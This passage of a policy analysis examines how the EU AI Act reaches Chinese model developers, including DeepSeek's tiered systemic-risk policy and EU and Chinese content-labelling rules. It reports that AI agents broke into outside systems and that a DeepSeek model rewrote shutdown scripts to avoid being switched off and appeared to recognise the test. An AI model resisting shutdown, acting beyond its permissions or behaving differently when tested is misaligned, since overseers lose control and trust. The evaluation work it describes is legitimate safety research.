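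Far more companies signed the EU's 2026 code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Zhang Ying counted about 190 signatories in early August, none of them a Chinese model developer. The only Chinese-owned company Zhang names is Lenovo, which mainly makes computers.

A provider's decision not to sign the GPAI Code is only weak evidence against a strong Brussels Effect. Meta also refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in July 2025, and nobody took that to mean it was leaving Europe. A company that does not sign can prove compliance in other ways, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, though under the guidelines it should expect more requests for information and for access to its models. DeepSeek has published a systemic-risk policy without signing, so not signing does not show that a company is ignoring systemic risk.

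Zhang Ying suggests another reason Chinese companies may hold back from signing. If a company signed, and promoted its open weights in Europe, Beijing might restrict the export of those weights. A company that stayed away would face higher compliance costs and lose its say in how the rules develop. If this is right, whether Chinese companies sign depends on pressure from Beijing as well as the EU's influence.

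### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its enforcement powers over model providers three weeks after they took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent the first letters on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it saw the process from their side.

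The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during the summer. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'Unreleased AI Models' Enter the Law's Field of Vision", 2026) adds Google to the recipients.

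"Asia" could mean Japan or South Korea, so the location alone is weak evidence. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article by the Spanish web consultant TIC's en la Web, provides better evidence. It describes a second set of questions, on copyright and transparency, sent especially to companies that had skipped the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. A Chinese open-weight developer could easily fit that description. The open-source exemption would not help it, because the copyright policy and the summary are the two duties the exemption leaves in place.

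Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not yet placed on the market. This matters in the American cases because the OpenAI model that broke out was still in internal testing. Chinese open-weight developers mostly do not raise the same difficulty, because a developer that has uploaded its weights for anyone to download cannot argue that the model is not yet on the market.

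### European demand for Chinese models

The Brussels Effect also depends on Chinese companies having European business they would not want to lose. Zhang Ying reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building the Qwen models into its product-design software. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Security of supply is another attraction. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, which reminded European customers that they can suddenly lose access to a foreign supplier, a risk that companies avoid if they run downloaded weights on their own servers.

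*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are also evaluating such models on secure infrastructure, though this does not mean they have approved them for regular use. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) describes regulators' concern that companies may be taking serious risks with these tools, sometimes without knowing that their software depends on a Chinese model.

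The EU has less leverage over Chinese providers when European companies download their models for free than when they buy services from them. Alibaba earns money from a cloud contract with Siemens and would lose that income if the Commission restricted Qwen. But DeepSeek earns nothing when a European company downloads its weights and runs them itself, so losing that user would harm little more than its reputation.

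### Why the effect may stop at the border

Even a Chinese company that fully complied in Europe might change nothing at home. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok abroad. The AI company MiniMax offers its companion chatbot as Xingye in China and as Talkie elsewhere. Companies can easily vary notices, labels and filters by country, so rules about them will probably spread less than Bradford's theory suggests.

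Training is harder to divide by market, because few companies will pay for a large training run twice. The AI Act requires providers to respect rights holders' decisions to opt out of having their work used for training. If a developer removed those works from its main dataset, the model it offers in China would be trained without them too. If any EU duty changes how Chinese companies build models for their home market, the copyright duty is a good candidate.

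Open weights also weaken the Commission's strongest sanction. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A provider can switch off access to a hosted model, but deleting the official download of an open-weight model would not remove the thousands of copies that may already be on other people's computers.

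China could also limit the supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

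Existing weights would therefore stay available, but future ones might not be released. If Beijing held back the best weights, European companies would have to use Chinese models through an API. The EU could then put more pressure on the provider, because the provider would have paying customers and a service that could be switched off. But many Europeans would lose their main reason for choosing a Chinese model, which is that they can run it themselves.

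### Enforcement against a company with no office in Europe

On paper, the Commission's powers do not depend on where a company is based. It can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine just for refusing to answer an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the same access to a model that the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. If a model's weights are open, the Commission's experts could start testing it without asking the developer.

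Fines may be hard to collect from companies outside Europe. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no European office. Clearview denies that EU law applies to it and has largely ignored the fines. A developer with all its assets in China could do the same, and an open-source developer below the compute threshold does not even need a representative in Europe.

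Italy has already tried to enforce other laws against DeepSeek, with mixed results. *Italian data privacy agency probes China's DeepSeek AI* (Armangau, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek how they handled Europeans' data. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Italy's competition authority had more success when it investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. So a Chinese company without a European office will sometimes cooperate, at least when the change is inexpensive.

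The AI Office would be asking for more than a warning label, and it has few staff to do so. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026, and Agence Europe reported earlier that year that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Member states are supposed to supervise many of the products built on these models, but only eight had named their single contact point for AI supervision to the Commission by March 2026, according to Gao's (2026) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI Regulation Enters the 'Substantive Enforcement' Stage").

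The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. An internal document seen by MLex shows that the AI Office has been watching DeepSeek closely because of concerns about state surveillance, military use and misuse by criminals, which are strong reasons to act. But an order against a popular Chinese model would most hurt the European companies that had built products on it, and would push them back towards the American suppliers they were trying to depend on less.

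## The case for agreement on technical safety and labelling alone

The EU and China disagree about what a chatbot may say about Xinjiang, but they could still agree that it should not help anyone make nerve gas. Some people therefore expect them to agree on a narrow set of technical matters without either giving up its political rules. These are tests for the most dangerous abilities of advanced models, labels on AI-generated content, and international standards that both sides help to write.

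### Four risks on both lists

The Safety and Security chapter of the GPAI Code lists four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess. DeepSeek has not signed the Code, but on 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its own systemic-risk policy, which also lists four.

| Risk | GPAI Code | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks, which AI makes easier for malicious people to carry out |
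| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers | Manipulating behaviour or beliefs on a large scale |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The same |

The Code goes further, because signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

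According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* ("DeepSeek Sets a 'Threshold' for Open Source"), DeepSeek's testers answer three questions in turn for each risk: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so.

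### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that users can reach only through a company's own service. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, so a model could be in L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks.

| Tier | How dangerous the model is | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
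|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as much as the strongest open-weight model, but less than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as much as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

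A red line is a level of danger that a developer must not cross. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Policy, Stricter Review for Open-Sourcing Its Strongest Models") (2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

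Before DeepSeek releases any model openly, it must also test the model with its guardrails turned off. The guardrails are filters that run on the company's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them.

An evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned shows how much this matters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published a week before the policy, compared the August version of V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their prompts to get around its defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The testers warn that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown benchmark as a test, so it may behave differently in real use.

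Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. If DeepSeek reached the same result under its new policy, V4 Pro would be in L1 for all four risks, and the company could release the weights under its ordinary procedure despite the 40% result. The tiers are mainly based on how a model's dangerous capabilities compare with those of its competitors, so a model with weak safeguards can still be in L1.

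The tiers also depend on which models other companies have released. If another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model can be more dangerous than its last one and stay in L1. The GPAI Code lets companies compare their models with others too, but the comparison only helps if the other model's risks are acceptable. DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest ones available, whether or not those are safe.

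### What the Code requires beyond DeepSeek's policy

A signatory of the safety chapter must give the AI Office its safety framework, as well as a risk report by the time the model is released, and must normally have outside evaluators test the model. After release, it must report serious incidents within two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of its weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

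DeepSeek's main promise is to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each release. According to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek Just Rewrote the Rules! Not Every Model Can Be Open-Sourced"), the card will include the risks assessed, a summary of the results and the reasons for releasing the model. Cheng, Zhao and Liu all describe approval inside the company, and none mentions a report to a regulator. DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses, according to ChinaTechNews. A European official would want to see that analysis if DeepSeek released an L3 model.

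Even so, DeepSeek has become much more open. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. Experts said at the time that Chinese companies kept such findings private to avoid damaging market confidence.

### Where the Chinese list comes from

Chinese documents covered these risks before the EU Code existed. TC260-003, the February 2024 document behind the filing tests, told providers to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for people using AI to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass marks for these risks. TC260 covered frontier risks again in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which AI Safety in China dates to 9 September 2024, ten months before the final Code.

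TC260 has updated the framework every September since. It produced version 2.0 (2025) with China's national cybersecurity emergency centre, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds an appendix on AI agents and warns in its preface that AI may begin to improve itself faster than humans can predict or control. The preface names the two earlier versions as the framework's basis, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") traces the series to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, but neither credits the EU.

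The topics on DeepSeek's list could therefore have come from China or from the international debate about AI safety, but the wording is harder to explain that way. In Zhao's account, DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI models autonomously. The GPAI Code lists misalignment with human intent or values first, then the same seven items in the same order. Cheng's summary of DeepSeek's security measures mentions unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model, and the Code lists the same three in the same order.

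Two teams working separately would be unlikely to produce such close matches, so whoever drafted DeepSeek's policy probably used the Code or a text derived from it, unless both drew on an older document. The matches are better evidence of EU influence than the fact that both lists have four items. But DeepSeek could easily borrow the Code's definitions without accepting supervision under it.

### One image, two sets of labels

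Labelling is the most practical part of the technical layer. Suppose a company's image generator produces a realistic 1,600-by-1,000-pixel picture of a flooded metro station.

In China, the image falls under the CAC's labelling measures and the national standard GB 45438-2025, both in force since 1 September 2025. The standard is compulsory, unlike the one for the filing tests. The company must label the picture with visible text that contains "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, together with 生成 ("generated") or 合成 ("synthesised"). The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, which here means 50 pixels.

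The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. A field called "AIGC" records that AI made the image and lists the company that provided it and a reference number. When someone posts the picture on a Chinese social network, the platform must check for this field, show a notice to users and add its own name and number to the metadata. If the field is missing but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it must mark the picture as suspected AI content.

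A user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The company may supply one if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a record for at least six months.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the company behind the generator to mark the image in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses the generator professionally must add a visible label, but only if the image is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. A newspaper that printed the image of the flooded station would need to label it, while a cartoon dragon would need only the hidden mark. For obviously artistic or satirical works, the label can be more discreet.

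The Act does not say which technology the hidden mark should use. Drafts of the EU's 2026 transparency code on marking and labelling combined digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark in the pixels. Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot, but a good watermark survives. The drafts also proposed a common icon built around the letters "AI".

| Part of the label | China | EU | Could one version serve both? |
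|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Compulsory wording and minimum size | Clear notice on deepfakes | Yes, for example "AI生成 / AI-generated", 50 pixels high |
| Metadata | "AIGC" field with the provider's name and a reference number | Mark that software can detect; signed metadata in the drafts of the code | Yes, one file can hold both |
| Invisible watermark | Encouraged | Included in the drafts of the code | Yes |
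| Check by the platform | Compulsory | Not part of Article 50 | No |

These marks could conflict if companies add them in the wrong order. Many Western companies use Content Credentials, an industry format that signs a file so that later changes can be detected. If a company signed an image and a Chinese platform then added its own metadata, the signature would no longer match the file. The platform would have to sign it again, or the company would have to rely on the watermark.

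Engineers could solve this problem without any agreement between Brussels and Beijing. An official in either place can open the file and check for the label without having to trust a foreign laboratory. Labelling is therefore the strongest of the three cases, though it also requires the least agreement about what is dangerous.

### What international standards can do

China and many EU countries already work on AI standards in the same committee. Their national delegations sit on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations.

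In Europe, JTC 21 can adopt an international text as a European standard, as it did with SC 42's AI vocabulary and risk management guidance. In China, a mirror committee, TC28/SC42, prepares the Chinese position and helps turn finished texts into national standards. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 became GB/T 45081-2024 this way. A company could therefore run one management system in both markets and describe it in the same terms.

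Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 would not satisfy the AI Act, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a firm's hiring software rejects too many older applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to consider the effects on them, but leaves it a lot of freedom to set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. The Act requires the firm to protect the applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever its business goals are. A certificate for the firm's management system also does not show that the hiring software is safe.

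The standard does little to meet China's requirements either. TC260 writes the tests for the CAC filing, while a separate committee, TC28/SC42, brings in SC 42's work. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still need to prepare its keyword list and test questions. International standards can give engineers in the EU and China a shared vocabulary and similar procedures, but following them is not enough to satisfy either regime.

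### Shared terms, different thresholds

The agreement on frontier risk looks less solid on the question of how much risk is acceptable. The GPAI Code sets no common limit, so signatories define their own risk tiers and must justify them to the AI Office. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, according to ChinaTechNews. A European company and a Chinese one could therefore both call the biological risk of their models "acceptable" while accepting very different levels of risk.

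Officials may also prioritise the same risk differently. CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, acknowledged in 2025 that very advanced AI could escape human control, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that CAICT gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The Code requires signatories always to assess four risks, including loss of control. Chinese priorities may be changing, though. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

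There is also little to hold DeepSeek to its policy. Liu doubts whether companies will keep their own promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The GPAI Code is voluntary too, but it is backed by Article 55 of the AI Act, which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. In China, TC260's framework is guidance. TC260's September 2025 guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, described in AI Safety in China, are the nearest Chinese parallel to the Code's incident reports, but they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

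Guidance can later become a stricter requirement, as it did with the filing tests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. If the CAC added tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to the filing, the EU and Chinese regimes would have much more in common.

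### Whose tests count

Chinese laboratories cannot yet assess high-risk systems under the AI Act, because Article 39 requires an agreement between the EU and their country. The EU has agreements of this kind for other products with countries such as Japan and Canada, but not with China. An agreement with China would have limited practical effect at first, because most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own systems.

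Article 39 does not cover general-purpose models, so the AI Office could read a Chinese evaluation of DeepSeek's model without waiting for a treaty. It has already shown some interest in Chinese expertise by choosing Concordia AI in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The invitation does not mean that Concordia AI meets those criteria.

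Its DeepSeek assessment would be a good test. DeepSeek paid for it, but the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The published results include the embarrassing 40% figure, which suggests that the evaluators had real freedom. However, they tested the model only through DeepSeek's API and did not examine its internals. The AI Office might also question whether a Chinese organisation could publish a finding that its government wanted to suppress.

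European testers can download an open-weight DeepSeek model and repeat the experiments themselves, so they need not take the Chinese results on trust. They cannot independently check DeepSeek's internal red-line analysis or incident records in this way.

European evidence seems less likely to help a company in China, because the Chinese filing has no place for a foreign regulator's evaluation. The CAC would have to decide whether an EU-supervised test for biological weapons risk could replace one of its own. The AI Office would also have to decide whether to rely on a safety margin that only DeepSeek and the Chinese authorities could check.
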